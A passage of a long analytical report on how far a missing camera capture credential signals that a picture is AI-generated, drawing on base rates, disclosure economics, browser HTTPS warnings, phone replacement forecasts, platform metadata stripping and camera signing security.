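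The table also shows that the implied truth effect, the tendency to assume that unlabeled pictures are real, can be partly justified. If no camera signed its pictures and 60 percent of AI-generated pictures reached viewers with an AI label, 800 genuine and 80 AI-generated pictures would have no mark. AI-generated pictures would make up 9.1 percent of the unmarked pictures, compared with 20 percent of all pictures. Viewers would therefore have reason to trust an unmarked picture more, but not to assume it was real.

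All of these percentages depend on how common AI-generated pictures are. Jia and colleagues give an example for AI detectors. Suppose 1 percent of pictures are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine pictures. Only about 48 percent of the flagged pictures would be AI-generated, because genuine pictures are so much more common.

A viewer who treats a missing credential as a sign of AI is using it as a detector that flags a share 1 − a − f of AI-generated pictures and 1 − c of genuine ones. Even if 95 percent of genuine pictures had credentials, this detector would flag the other 5 percent, five times the rate in the detector example. If 1 percent of pictures were AI-generated and none of those had a label, only about 17 percent of the unmarked pictures would be AI-generated.

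### Why the average is misleading about deception

Viewers can't necessarily relax when a is larger than c, because the people who label AI-generated pictures are mostly not the people who use them to deceive.

In the row with c at 0.5 and a at 0.6, suppose that 150 of the 200 AI-generated pictures are harmless jokes, advertisements and illustrations, and the other 50 are attempts to deceive. If 120 of the harmless pictures and none of the deceptive ones have a label, the overall share with a label is still 60 percent. The unknown class then contains 400 genuine pictures, 30 harmless AI-generated ones and 50 deceptive ones.

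Of the pictures without a credential, 16.7 percent are AI-generated, compared with 20 percent of all 1,000 pictures. But 10.4 percent are AI-generated and meant to deceive, up from 5 percent overall. A missing credential therefore makes it less likely that a picture is AI-generated, but about twice as likely that someone is trying to deceive the viewer with AI.

If *a* covers only deceptive pictures, it is zero, and the formula again gives a ratio of 1 / 0.5, or 2. Because deceivers can avoid or remove labels, any estimate of *a* that covers all AI-generated pictures will be too high for deceptive ones. A viewer who is worried about deception should assume that *a* is close to zero, whatever the average is.

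Better labeling by cooperative companies does not fix this. If they labeled all 150 harmless pictures, the unknown class would have 400 genuine and 50 deceptive pictures. The deceptive share would rise slightly, to 11.1 percent, so the labels would not reassure a viewer about an unmarked picture of a flooded street.

A forger may also try to obtain a false capture credential, so f could be higher for deceptive pictures than for AI-generated pictures in general. If 10 of the 50 deceptive pictures had one, the ratio for deceptive pictures would fall from 2 to 1.6. Unmarked pictures would look a little safer, but only because 10 fakes would now be classed as authentic, where they could do more damage.

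### Judging a picture by its source

Coverage also varies between sources, so a viewer who knows something about the source can often judge an unmarked picture much more accurately than the average coverage would allow. Suppose a news agency signs 98 percent of the pictures it publishes. Of 1,000 pictures circulating under its name, 800 are genuine and 200 are fakes that other people have attributed to it. Only 16 of the genuine pictures have no credential. If none of the fakes have an AI label or a false credential, 200 of the 216 unmarked pictures, or about 93 percent, are fake.

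The likelihood ratio here is 1 / 0.02, or 50. That is a maximum, because some fakes may have labels. If half of them did, the ratio would be 25 and the fake share of the unmarked pictures would be about 86 percent. The calculation also works for fakes made without AI, such as an amateur's photograph with the agency's name added, because it depends on whether the agency published the picture, not on how somebody made it.

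Jia and colleagues draw a similar distinction for watermarks, writing that an absent mark "remains inconclusive" outside the services that take part in the marking system. A news agency that signs almost all its pictures is a small system of this kind, so a viewer can expect a picture credited to the agency to be signed.

But a ratio of 50 applies only where viewers can expect to see the agency's credentials. If somebody reposts the agency's pictures on a social network that keeps the credentials on one upload in ten, coverage there falls from 98 percent to 9.8 percent. About 722 of the 800 genuine pictures would be unmarked, and the chance that an unmarked picture is fake would be 21.7 percent, only slightly above the initial 20 percent. An editor should therefore look for the picture on the agency's own website or news feed before concluding anything from the missing credential.

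The 2 percent of pictures that the agency does not sign may all come from hostile places where newsrooms avoid cameras that sign, for fear of surveillance. Coverage in those places would then be zero, so a missing credential would be no evidence of a fake. An editor who used the agency-wide figure would reject genuine photographs taken at the greatest risk.

The same approach works for individuals. Suppose the resident who photographed the flooded street sends the picture to an editor and says it is the original JPEG from a Pixel 10's own camera app. Google's phone signs every such picture, so a missing record contradicts the resident's account. The resident may have sent an edited or forwarded copy by mistake, but the editor has a good reason to ask. If the resident instead says the picture came from a 2019 phone, the missing record fits that account and the editor learns nothing from it.

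An editor may learn more by asking which phone took the picture and requesting the original file, which no platform has had a chance to strip of credentials, than by running a credential checker.

The less viewers hold a missing credential against people who cannot sign their pictures, the more a forger gains by pretending to be one of them. Someone who has made a fake flood picture can say that it came from an old phone or that it is a screenshot a neighbor forwarded. Either story would explain the missing credential, and an editor may have no way to disprove it.

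### When silence is bad news

Since the 1980s, economists have studied what a buyer should conclude when a seller who could provide information about a product stays silent.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie. If the seller gives no number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Since buyers assume the worst, the seller does best by revealing the true number.

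Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show how this happens step by step. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only those with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would be better off revealing their grades too. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 would gain by doing the same. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain by revealing their grades.

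Milgrom independently reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In the paper's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one but cannot misreport it. In equilibrium, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the buyer, who regards anything left out with "extreme skepticism."

If these conditions held for photographs, Rose would be right. Every photographer with a genuine picture would attach a credential to set it apart from the fakes, and only fakes would lack one. In the formula, c would be 1, the bottom of the fraction would be zero, and a missing credential would prove the picture fake.

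The conditions are demanding, though. Grossman assumes that disclosure costs practically nothing, that outsiders can verify it, and that buyers know the seller has the information. Milgrom acknowledges that the model in effect lets the buyer detect when the seller is concealing something. Milgrom suggests an alternative in which the amount of information the seller has is random and impossible to verify, but does not pursue it.

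Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied managers who may or may not have information about their company's value. A manager without any cannot prove it, so when a manager stays silent, investors can't tell whether the manager has no information or bad news. Managers with bad news can therefore hide among those with no information, and unraveling stops partway.

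The value that investors infer from silence is an average of the two groups:

value inferred from silence = (p × m + (1 − p) × s × b) / (p + (1 − p) × s)

Here p is the chance that a manager has no information, m is the average value of all companies, s is the share of informed managers who stay silent, and b is the average value of those managers' companies. Informed managers stay silent if their news is worse than some cutoff. A manager at the cutoff does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so the cutoff must equal the value that investors infer from silence.

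Smith's grades show how much difference this makes. Suppose one student in five has no transcript and cannot prove it, and that these students are otherwise typical, with an average of 3.0. The cutoff is then about 2.62. Out of every 100 students, 20 are silent because they have no transcript and about 25 because their grades are below the cutoff. Employers treat all 45 as 2.62 students. This helps the students who are hiding their grades, who average only 2.31, and hurts those without transcripts, who average 3.0.

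If only 1 percent of students had no transcript, the cutoff would fall to about 2.18, close to the worst possible grade. People assume nearly the worst about someone who doesn't disclose only when almost everyone can. Likewise, a picture's missing credential is strong evidence only when coverage is very high.

The photographer with an old phone is in the same position as the student without a transcript. If there are only two kinds of picture, genuine and fake, and no fake has a label or a false credential, the economists' average gives the same AI shares as the table above. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the common theme of this research is that unraveling fails when the sender cannot prove she lacks evidence. That is hard to fix for photographs. The resident could show the editor the old phone in person, but the phone cannot sign a record of its age,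 so it cannot send one the editor could trust.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these models by treating every obstacle to disclosure as a cost that the sender knows and the audience does not. The cost is infinite for someone who has nothing to disclose and zero for someone who can disclose freely. A sender discloses if the value of disclosing, minus the cost, is at least the value the audience infers from silence.

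If viewers became more suspicious of unsigned pictures, only some photographers would respond. Someone whose phone signs by default would have a credential anyway. Someone with an old phone could not add one to pictures already taken, however harshly viewers judged them. The people who would change their behavior are those in between, such as an activist who could sign but fears that the record would help the police. Greater suspicion would increase the share of pictures that are signed partly by pushing people like this to take a risk they had sensibly avoided.

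The economic models also assume that silence is the sender's choice and that the audience knows how many people cannot disclose. With pictures, a platform may have removed a credential that the photographer wanted to keep, and viewers mostly don't know c. A viewer who overestimates c will be too suspicious of unmarked pictures. Someone who believes coverage is 95 percent when it is really 50 percent will think an unmarked picture has an 83 percent chance of being AI-generated, when the true figure is 33 percent.

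Actual disclosure also differs from what the simplest models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues found that many companies' earnings forecasts contained bad news, which cannot occur in models without random costs. A comparable case among pictures is an artist who willingly labels an illustration as AI-generated even though nobody would have checked.

### How browsers came to warn about unencrypted sites

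Supporters of signed cameras can point to web encryption, which has already gone from rare to expected. HTTPS encrypts web pages, but HTTP does not, so someone else on the network can read or change a page sent over HTTP before it reaches the visitor. For years, browsers marked encrypted sites as secure and left the rest unmarked or nearly so. Google's Chrome reversed this in stages as encryption spread.

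| When | Encrypted share of Chrome page visits | How Chrome treated unencrypted pages |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 30 to 45% | Neutral icon |
| September 2016 | Over half on desktop computers | Google announced a "not secure" label, from January 2017, for pages that collect passwords or card numbers |
| February 2018 | Over 68% on Android and Windows, over 78% on Chrome OS and Mac | Google announced the label for all unencrypted pages, from July 2018 |
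| October 2025 | About 97 to 99% for public sites | Google announced that Chrome would ask permission before opening an unencrypted public site, from October 2026 |

Schechter (2016), in *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, explains why Google wanted to replace the neutral icon on unencrypted pages, and why it did so in stages. Research had found that people do not see the lack of a "secure" icon as a warning, so leaving these pages unmarked did not protect anyone. But people also stop noticing warnings that appear too often, so Google started with the pages where a mistake would do the most harm.

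Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018) extended Chrome's "Not secure" label to every unencrypted (HTTP) page, after more than two-thirds of traffic on the main systems was encrypted. In *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (2018), Schechter wrote that HTTP use had previously been "too high" to put a strong red warning on all HTTP pages. From October 2018, Chrome showed the red warning when someone entered data on an HTTP page. It also began removing the word "Secure" from encrypted sites, so that a page with no mark would be a safe one.

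Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) write in *HTTPS by default* that high adoption made stronger measures possible. Google went ahead as planned. On October 21, 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks all users for permission by default before making these connections.

The obvious lesson for pictures is to warn about missing credentials only once a high share of pictures carry them. Warnings should start where both that share and the stakes are unusually high, such as pictures under the name of an agency that signs nearly everything. The rest of the comparison is much weaker.

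Chrome's warning was accurate at every stage, because an unencrypted connection is insecure however many other sites use encryption. Google delayed the warning so that people wouldn't get annoyed or stop paying attention to it. In every example above, a label calling unsigned pictures "not authentic" would be false for most of them at 50 percent coverage. A label reading "no credential found" would be accurate, but viewers would have to work out what that meant.

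Website owners could also fix the problem themselves by getting a free certificate and switching to HTTPS, which protects every page on the site, including pages written decades ago. But a photograph taken in 2015 can never gain a capture credential, and a person whose phone cannot sign pictures may have to buy a new one. Encryption also involves only the browser and the site, while a picture can pass through several apps and platforms, any of which may remove its credential.

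One group of sites could not easily comply. Home routers and company intranets often use private addresses that exist on many networks at once, so no single owner can prove control of the address and get a certificate. Thompson and colleagues exempted these sites from the default warnings. Exempting people who cannot disclose is sensible, but Chrome can do it because it can recognize a private address. A checker cannot reliably recognize a picture from an old phone, because unsigned metadata is so easy to forge.

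Viewers would also see warnings more often than Chrome users do. In Google's trial of the permission request, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, partly because Chrome doesn't repeat a warning for an unencrypted site that someone visits regularly. Suppose a person scrolls past 300 pictures a day, of which 240 are genuine. If 95 percent of the genuine ones carried credentials, the other 12 would still trigger warnings, or 84 a week. Skipping repeat warnings would not help much, because most pictures in a feed are new to the viewer.

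## How many pictures would arrive without a credential

Warning viewers about every unsigned picture would be tolerable only if nearly all genuine pictures reached them with a capture credential. At the end of 2026, the share that do, called coverage (c), is probably well below 1 percent. Few phones sign their pictures, and social networks often remove the credentials from pictures that have them. California's rules may raise coverage from 2028, but old phones will stay in use for years, and some credentials will still be lost at each step between the camera and the viewer.

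### Which cameras sign pictures now

Phones matter most because people take most of their pictures with them. Google's Pixel 10 requires the least of its owner because it signs pictures by default, with nothing extra to buy or install.

Apple's optional Reference Image mode is available only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which start at $1,199 and $1,299. Apple did not offer it in China at launch, and iPhone 18 Pro owners in the European Union could view reference images but not capture them (Apple, 2026). The Photos app keeps the reference image beside the main photograph, so someone who posts only the main photograph posts it without the proof.

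Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, which went on sale in early 2025, attach Content Credentials to pictures made or changed with the phone's AI tools. These credentials label AI use, so they do not raise the share of ordinary photos that carry a credential.

Among makers of dedicated cameras, Sony has gone furthest in offering signing to ordinary customers. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that the company opened its signing service to individual photographers on December 2, 2026, after three years of offering it only to news organizations. The service works on ten camera models and requires a $24.99 annual license. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tells photographers to buy and activate the license before they start shooting.

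To show other people the result of signing a picture, the photographer uploads it to Sony, which issues a report with its own web address. A free plan covers one report a month after the first month, and 30 a month cost another $7.99, so a photographer who wants a report for most working days would pay about $121 a year before tax. A social network that strips metadata, including the record inside the file, will normally leave a link in the post alone, but the link is lost as soon as somebody saves the picture and posts it elsewhere.

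| Maker | What it signs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | JPEG photographs from the Pixel 10's own camera app | Every owner, by default |
| Apple | Photographs taken in Reference mode | iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max owners who choose the mode, except in China and the EU at launch |
| Sony | JPEG and raw photographs | Owners of ten models who buy a license; news organizations can also verify video |
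| Leica | Photographs from several models | Owners of those models |
| Canon | Pictures taken for news organizations | News organizations, since May 2026 |
| Nikon | Nothing at present | Nobody, since Nikon suspended its service in 2025 over a security flaw |

Leica sold the first consumer camera that signs its pictures, the M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the C2PA standard but, as Stout notes, have yet to release anything that uses it. The progress of these companies matters a great deal to newsrooms, but it affects few of the pictures in a typical feed because together they sell far fewer cameras than the phone industry sells phones.

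### How quickly signing phones would spread

A phone that cannot sign usually stays that way until its owner replaces it, so the share of phones that can sign depends on how fast people buy new ones. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Replacement Rate / Cycle Forecast by 88 Countries* puts the share of smartphones replaced worldwide in 2024 at 23.7 percent.

Suppose that signing Pixels have made up 1 percent of the phones sold since Google announced the Pixel 10 in August 2025. People have replaced about 30 percent of the world's phones in that time, so roughly 0.3 percent of the phones in use today sign by default. Even if every picture from those phones kept its credential, a missing credential would raise the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 20 percent to 20.05 percent. If signing phones were ten times as common, perhaps because another large maker had started signing without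 announcing it, the chance would be only 20.5 percent.

The same rate gives a forecast. Assume that every phone made from January 1, 2028 signs its pictures, and that each year people replace a share r of the phones in use, chosen at random. After t years, the share of phones that sign is:

signing share = 1 − (1 − r)^t

With r at 0.237, 76.3 percent of phones are still old after one year, 58.2 percent after two and 44.4 percent after three.

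| End of | Signing share if people replace 23.7% a year | Signing share if people replace 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 24% | 20% |
| 2029 | 42% | 36% |
| 2030 | 56% | 49% |
| 2032 | 74% | 67% |
| 2037 | 93% | 89% |

The slower column may be the better guide, because a shortage of memory chips has made phones scarcer and more expensive. MacTech's *Apple likely to weather the ongoing memory shortage* (2026) reports a forecast by Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, that manufacturers will ship just under 1.1 billion smartphones in 2026, down 12 percent from 2025 and the fewest since 2013. The firm expects the shortage to last well into 2027. Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone Shipments in 2026 to See Sharpest Decline on Record* predicts that people will keep their phones for "well beyond four years". If people kept them for five years, they would replace 20 percent of phones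 each year.

An American survey suggests faster replacement, but it measures how long one person keeps a phone, and the phone may then go to a relative or a second-hand buyer. BGR's *People Are Keeping Their Smartphones For Longer* cites the survey, in which the average American kept a phone for about 29 months, up from 22 months in 2016. If phones went out of use at that age, 41 percent would be replaced each year, and 80 percent of American phones would sign by the end of 2030. SlashGear's *Why Fewer People Are Upgrading Their Phones* reports that the average device traded in during 2025 was 3.88 years old, a record, according to the insurer Assurant. Many of those phones will take pictures for years more.

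People also tend to replace their oldest phones first, not at random, which would speed up the change. If everyone kept a phone for exactly 4.2 years, the average that TechInsights' rate implies, every phone would sign its pictures by early 2032. The true path probably lies between this and the random model, with a long tail of old phones that pass to new owners instead of going out of use.

Other assumptions in the model favor supporters of signing. The model assumes that every manufacturer in the world signs, although AB 853 covers only devices produced for sale in California. China requires labels on AI-generated content but, as Katz points out, has no comparable rules for hardware makers. The model also assumes that manufacturers will sign their records, which AB 853 does not clearly require.

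The share of phones that sign their pictures could also be lower if the law covers only models first produced after 2027, because older models could stay on sale without the feature. Suppose older models make up half of the phones sold in 2028 and a quarter of those sold in 2029. At the end of 2029, 27 percent of phones would sign their pictures, compared with 42 percent in the table.

Signing cameras would also spread unevenly. The shortage has hit cheap phones hardest. IDC (2026), another market research firm, expects shipments of Android phones to fall 24.3 percent in 2026 and iPhone shipments to fall only 1.3 percent. People who buy cheap or second-hand phones would get signing cameras last. By 2032 a missing credential might be fairly unusual on a picture from San Francisco and still normal on one from Lagos, so a viewer who relied on the worldwide average would misjudge both.

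### Pictures older than signing

Replacing cameras faster doesn't help with pictures that already exist. Somebody can sign an old photograph today, but Young and colleagues note that a record added to older media contains the signer's own statements about where the media came from. If a museum scans a 1970s print of a flooded street and signs the scan in 2029, the signature shows that the museum vouched for the scan in 2029. This is useful to anyone who trusts the museum, but the picture still belongs in the unknown class.

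People often look at old pictures in news archives, family albums and anniversary posts. If one in ten of the genuine pictures a person sees in 2037 were taken with phones and cameras that could not sign, c would be 0.9 even if every newer picture arrived with its credential intact. For c to reach 0.95, where a missing credential becomes strong evidence, no more than one picture in 20 could date from before signing, and the other 19 would all have to arrive with their credentials intact.

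### What happens to a signed picture before anyone posts it

This example follows 1,000 genuine pictures to show how the losses build up. They are taken when half of the phones in use can sign, which happens around the middle of 2030 in the faster version of the model. The rates at each step below are guesses, apart from the first. If everyone takes the same number of pictures, 500 of the 1,000 come from signing phones.

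The count falls again when owners turn signing off. If 90 percent leave it on, 450 pictures remain. A share that high is plausible only because AB 853 turns the record on by default. If signing were an optional mode like Apple's, and people used it for 10 percent of their pictures, only 50 would remain.

Messaging and social media apps may not sign the pictures people take in them. If 80 percent of pictures come from an app that signs, 360 are left.

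The file format and later editing reduce the number further. Google signs JPEG photographs, so a Pixel owner who saves only raw files gets no credential. Some programs keep the credential through editing. Lynch and Hanna explain that Google Photos adds a new record when somebody edits a JPEG that already has one, whether or not the edit uses AI. Other programs may drop the record, and a screenshot never has one. In testing for a guide to AI labels, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before posting it removed the metadata that platforms rely on. A capture credential stored the same way would face the same risk. If 70 percent of the remaining credentials survive these steps, 252 of the original 1,000 pictures still have one when somebody posts them.

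### What social networks do with credentials

Suppose the social network then keeps the credentials of half the pictures. That leaves 126 out of 1,000, and the whole chain is:

c = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.126

With no AI labels, a coverage of about 0.13 would raise a 20 percent suspicion to about 22 percent.

Half may be too optimistic, judging by journalists' tests. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters generated a single clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. The label did not mention AI.

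One AI-generated clip cannot show how often platforms remove credentials from camera photographs. But a capture credential is stored in a file the same way, so software that removes one would probably remove the other. The result is also more than a year old, and California's ban on stripping credentials does not start until January 2027.

Indicator has twice measured whether platforms label AI content, which is a slightly different question. For the first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator made 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, at 55 percent. TikTok labeled only videos made with its own tool.

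The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67 percent of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images, or 14 percent. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether an item was labeled depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device the auditor used to upload it.

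A platform can show its own label and still delete the C2PA record, or keep the record and show nothing. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read C2PA data only for internal purposes. The audits therefore measure what a viewer sees in a feed, and are only a rough guide to what survives in the file. If the last step of the chain uses the October 2025 rate of 33 percent, c falls from 0.126 to about 0.083, and a missing credential raises a 20 percent suspicion to 21.4 percent.

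Some failures happened because the platform could not read the record. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta marks its AI images with a field in ordinary photo metadata. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. OpenAI and Google both put the same information in C2PA manifests, yet Pinterest recognized OpenAI's and missed Google's. Camera makers could run into the same problem. Katz wrote in August 2026 that Apple had not committed to C2PA, and a platform that looks only for C2PA manifests would not recognize an Apple reference image. Apple has given other companies' apps a way to display these images, but each app has to add it.

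Platforms have started to show camera credentials. YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" notice in 2024, and PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) reports that it appears only if the creator used a supported camera, program or app that attaches secure metadata. Viewers find the notice in the expanded description, as with the Sora clip. It would be easier to measure how often Instagram's planned label for pictures from Pixel phones appears, because a tester could post a hundred Pixel photographs and count the labels.

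The chain also counts only one upload, but a picture may be uploaded several times. A neighbor might save the flood picture from a messaging app and post it to a social network, and a stranger might then copy it to another. If each service keeps half of the credentials it receives, one in eight survives three uploads, and if each keeps 90 percent, 73 percent survive.

Better platforms alone would not bring coverage close to the level where a missing credential means much. If platforms kept 90 percent of credentials and the other guesses stayed the same, coverage c would be about 0.42 at the end of 2037, when 93 percent of phones could sign. To reach 75 percent coverage, each of the five steps would have to keep about 94 percent of the pictures that reach it. To reach 95 percent, each would have to keep about 99 percent.

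The chain treats each loss as independent, which is wrong for people who care about proof. A photojournalist who buys a signing camera will probably also leave the setting on, use an editor that preserves the record, and deliver the original file. Such people's pictures could carry credentials far more often than everyone else's, which is another reason to judge a missing credential by the picture's source.

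### How many AI-generated pictures carry a readable label

The reach of AI labels (a) is harder to estimate, because it depends on which tools people use, and nobody can count the pictures people make privately. Some of the largest generators add more than one label. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 as adding both C2PA credentials and Google's SynthID watermark. Google adds SynthID to images from its own models. But Midjourney, a popular image generator, still added no manifest in August 2026, according to Katz. Indicator found in March that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its AI site, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

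Companies whose systems have a million monthly users or fewer came under California's labeling duty only in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Even a willing small company would need time to catch up if it had never labeled anything.

The record of the larger companies does not suggest that they will all be quick. The law already requires them to offer a tool that recognizes their own output. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a check of 13 companies, made with WITNESS in August 2026, that found no dedicated public tool at seven of them. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognized every image its own generator had made.

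These failures matter because a label is useful only if the viewer's software can read it. In an example from January 2026, reporters at The Intercept (2026) gave Google's Gemini app an image that the White House had posted on X and asked whether it contained SynthID. Gemini gave them different answers about the same image. This is only one case, but a viewer who had asked once would not have known that the answer was unreliable.

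The biggest gap is in models that people run themselves. Wu and colleagues describe several image generators whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make the model work), including Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 and Tencent's HunyuanImage-3.0. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, run it without the developer's service, and leave out any labeling step the developer included in the software.

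Besides its rule for download sites, the law has a rule for licensees. Under SB 1000, a developer that knows an identifiable licensee has changed its system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the license or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the problem or stop using the system. But developers do not have to investigate what their licensees do, as Morrison Foerster notes, and someone at home who generates a fake picture of a flood is unlikely to be noticed.

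Labels also disappear after a cooperative company adds them. Metadata is fragile in AI pictures for the same reasons as in camera pictures, and many people lose it by accident. Watermarks last longer, but Senator Becker wrote in a statement printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that some ways of marking content cannot yet withstand file compression, added noise or conversion to another format. Some people also remove labels on purpose.

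Indicator's audits allow a rough estimate of a. They used tools from companies that have promised to label their output, so they leave out Midjourney, small generators and private models. If, as another guess, 70 percent of AI-generated pictures come from tools like these, and platforms label a third of those pictures, as they did in October 2025, a is about 0.23. The March 2026 results would put a between 0.10 on Instagram and 0.47 on LinkedIn and Pinterest.

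A viewer who checks pictures for hidden watermarks could do better than one who only looks at the feed. If detectors could read the marks on 90 percent of the pictures from cooperative companies, *a* would be 0.63. But the viewer would have to try each company's detector in turn, and in August several of the 13 companies had no detector.

### Which way the balance leans

Today a is much larger than c. If a is 0.23 and c is 0.003, 77 percent of AI-generated pictures and 99.7 percent of genuine ones reach viewers without a credential, and a missing credential lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated from 20 percent to about 16 percent. Only the direction of this change is fairly secure, because the 70 percent is a guess and Indicator's sample does not match the mix of AI pictures that people see. Even on Instagram, which had the lowest labeling rate in either audit, c would have to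 be more than 30 times the estimate for the direction to reverse.

For pictures that someone made to deceive, a is close to zero, and with c at 0.003 a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing credential. The table shows both cases, each starting from a 20 percent chance. For 2037, the assumption is that platforms preserve 90 percent of both kinds of record.

| Situation | c | a | Chance that an unmarked picture is AI-generated | The same chance if nobody labels the AI pictures |
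|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 0.003 | 0.23 | 16% | 20% |
| Middle of 2030, illustrative chain | 0.126 | 0.23 | 18% | 22% |
| End of 2037, platforms keep 90% | 0.42 | 0.63 | 14% | 30% |

Better platforms would not necessarily make a missing credential more suspicious, because a network that stops stripping metadata preserves AI labels as well as capture credentials. The comparison therefore depends largely on how common each kind of record is before upload. With the guesses above, 70 percent of AI-generated pictures start out with a label. Even if every phone could sign, only about 50 percent of genuine pictures would still have a credential when somebody posted them. Under those assumptions, c never exceeds a, however much metadata the platforms preserve.

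Those figures could shift if people used more private models, which would reduce a, or if phone makers got signing to work in nearly every app and editor, which would raise c. Apple also intends to put SynthID in most edited iPhone pictures, depending on the edit, through a software update later in 2026. Some genuine photographs would then leave the unknown class because they had an AI label, without c rising.

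## Whether a camera's signature can be trusted when it is present

Even while coverage is far below 1 percent, a credential could be useful on the few pictures that carry one. When an editor receives a signed picture of the flooded street, the probability that a camera really took it depends partly on f, the false-credential rate.

For a picture with a credential, the likelihood ratio is f / c, where f and c are the shares of AI-generated and genuine pictures whose credentials reach viewers. Suppose f is 0.3 percent and c is 30 percent. The ratio is then 0.01, so a credential lowers a 20 percent chance that a picture is AI-generated to about 0.25 percent. If forgers raised f to 15 percent, the ratio would be 0.5 and the chance would fall only to 11 percent. Phone sales and platforms largely determine c, while f depends mostly on how hard it is to make a device sign a picture it did not take.

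### Why a camera is harder to protect than a data center

A camera's owner has the device in hand, can take it apart, and may want to forge a picture. An AI company that labels its output usually signs it on its own servers, which an attacker has to break into from outside. Young and colleagues consider these signing services very well protected, mainly because the people who run them want them to work properly.

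Cameras also have to work without a connection. A signing service can detect and refuse unusual requests, but a phone with no signal, in a flooded town for example, has to sign pictures on its own.

The private key is inside the device too. A chip can stop anyone from copying the key, but the camera still has to use it, so a forger who gets the camera to sign a picture of the forger's choosing has a valid signature without seeing the key. Young and colleagues write that most platforms have hardware that prevents copying, but very little that stops an unauthorized program from using a key.

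An early Nikon image authentication system failed to keep its signing key secret. In 2011 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the key from Nikon cameras. It signed altered pictures with the key, and Nikon's own checking software accepted them as originals.

How well a device can protect its signing process depends on its type. On an ordinary computer, the owner can usually replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the provenance record. Phones are easier to secure because Android and iOS can detect many changes an owner makes to the system, and can report cryptographically whether an app is running unmodified. Dedicated cameras range from cheap models without special protection to professional ones that may have secure chips.

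Young and colleagues conclude that high-confidence results are not feasible when a conventional offline device adds the record. They consider it essential to build cameras and phones with secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of the hardware that the rest of the device cannot read or change. Microsoft has some interest in this conclusion because it sells cloud services, and the researchers say they worry that weak devices could damage the reputation of cloud signing. But they also want secure signing to be widely available on phones and cameras, because people in dangerous places often have no internet connection.

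### How Google checks a phone before certifying it

Google's Pixel 10 is one of the strongest designs on the market. According to Lynch and Hanna, the phone has to pass a series of checks before it gets a certificate:

1. When the phone starts, its main chip begins a chain of trust that extends from the hardware to the operating system.
2. The phone's separate security chip, the Titan M2, creates a new pair of keys for the camera app and keeps the private one inside.
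3. The hardware produces an attestation, which is a signed report on the state of the phone, and the phone sends it to Google.
4. Google's certificate authority uses the report to confirm that the phone is genuine, that it started with a certified version of Android, that a registered app asked for the key, and that the security chip created it. The report also shows how recently the phone received security fixes.
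5. Google issues a certificate, which the phone uses for only one picture.

When the resident photographs the flood, the security chip signs the record and a protected clock supplies the time. The clock is separate from the one the owner can set, and it keeps running offline as long as the phone stays on.

These checks establish that the right app on an apparently uncompromised phone asked for the key. They do not cover the picture's path from the sensor to the signature, which runs through the phone's ordinary software. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, both of which need current security patches.

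That dependence is a weakness. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI-generated picture with a valid credential from the Pixel Camera app, even though the app has the highest assurance level C2PA currently defines.

Google can respond to a security flaw by refusing new certificates to phones that have not installed the fix. Forgeries that a phone has already signed are harder to deal with. Google could revoke the certificate on a reported forgery, but because each certificate covers only one picture, it presumably could not find the phone's other forgeries.

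### How Apple signs at the sensor

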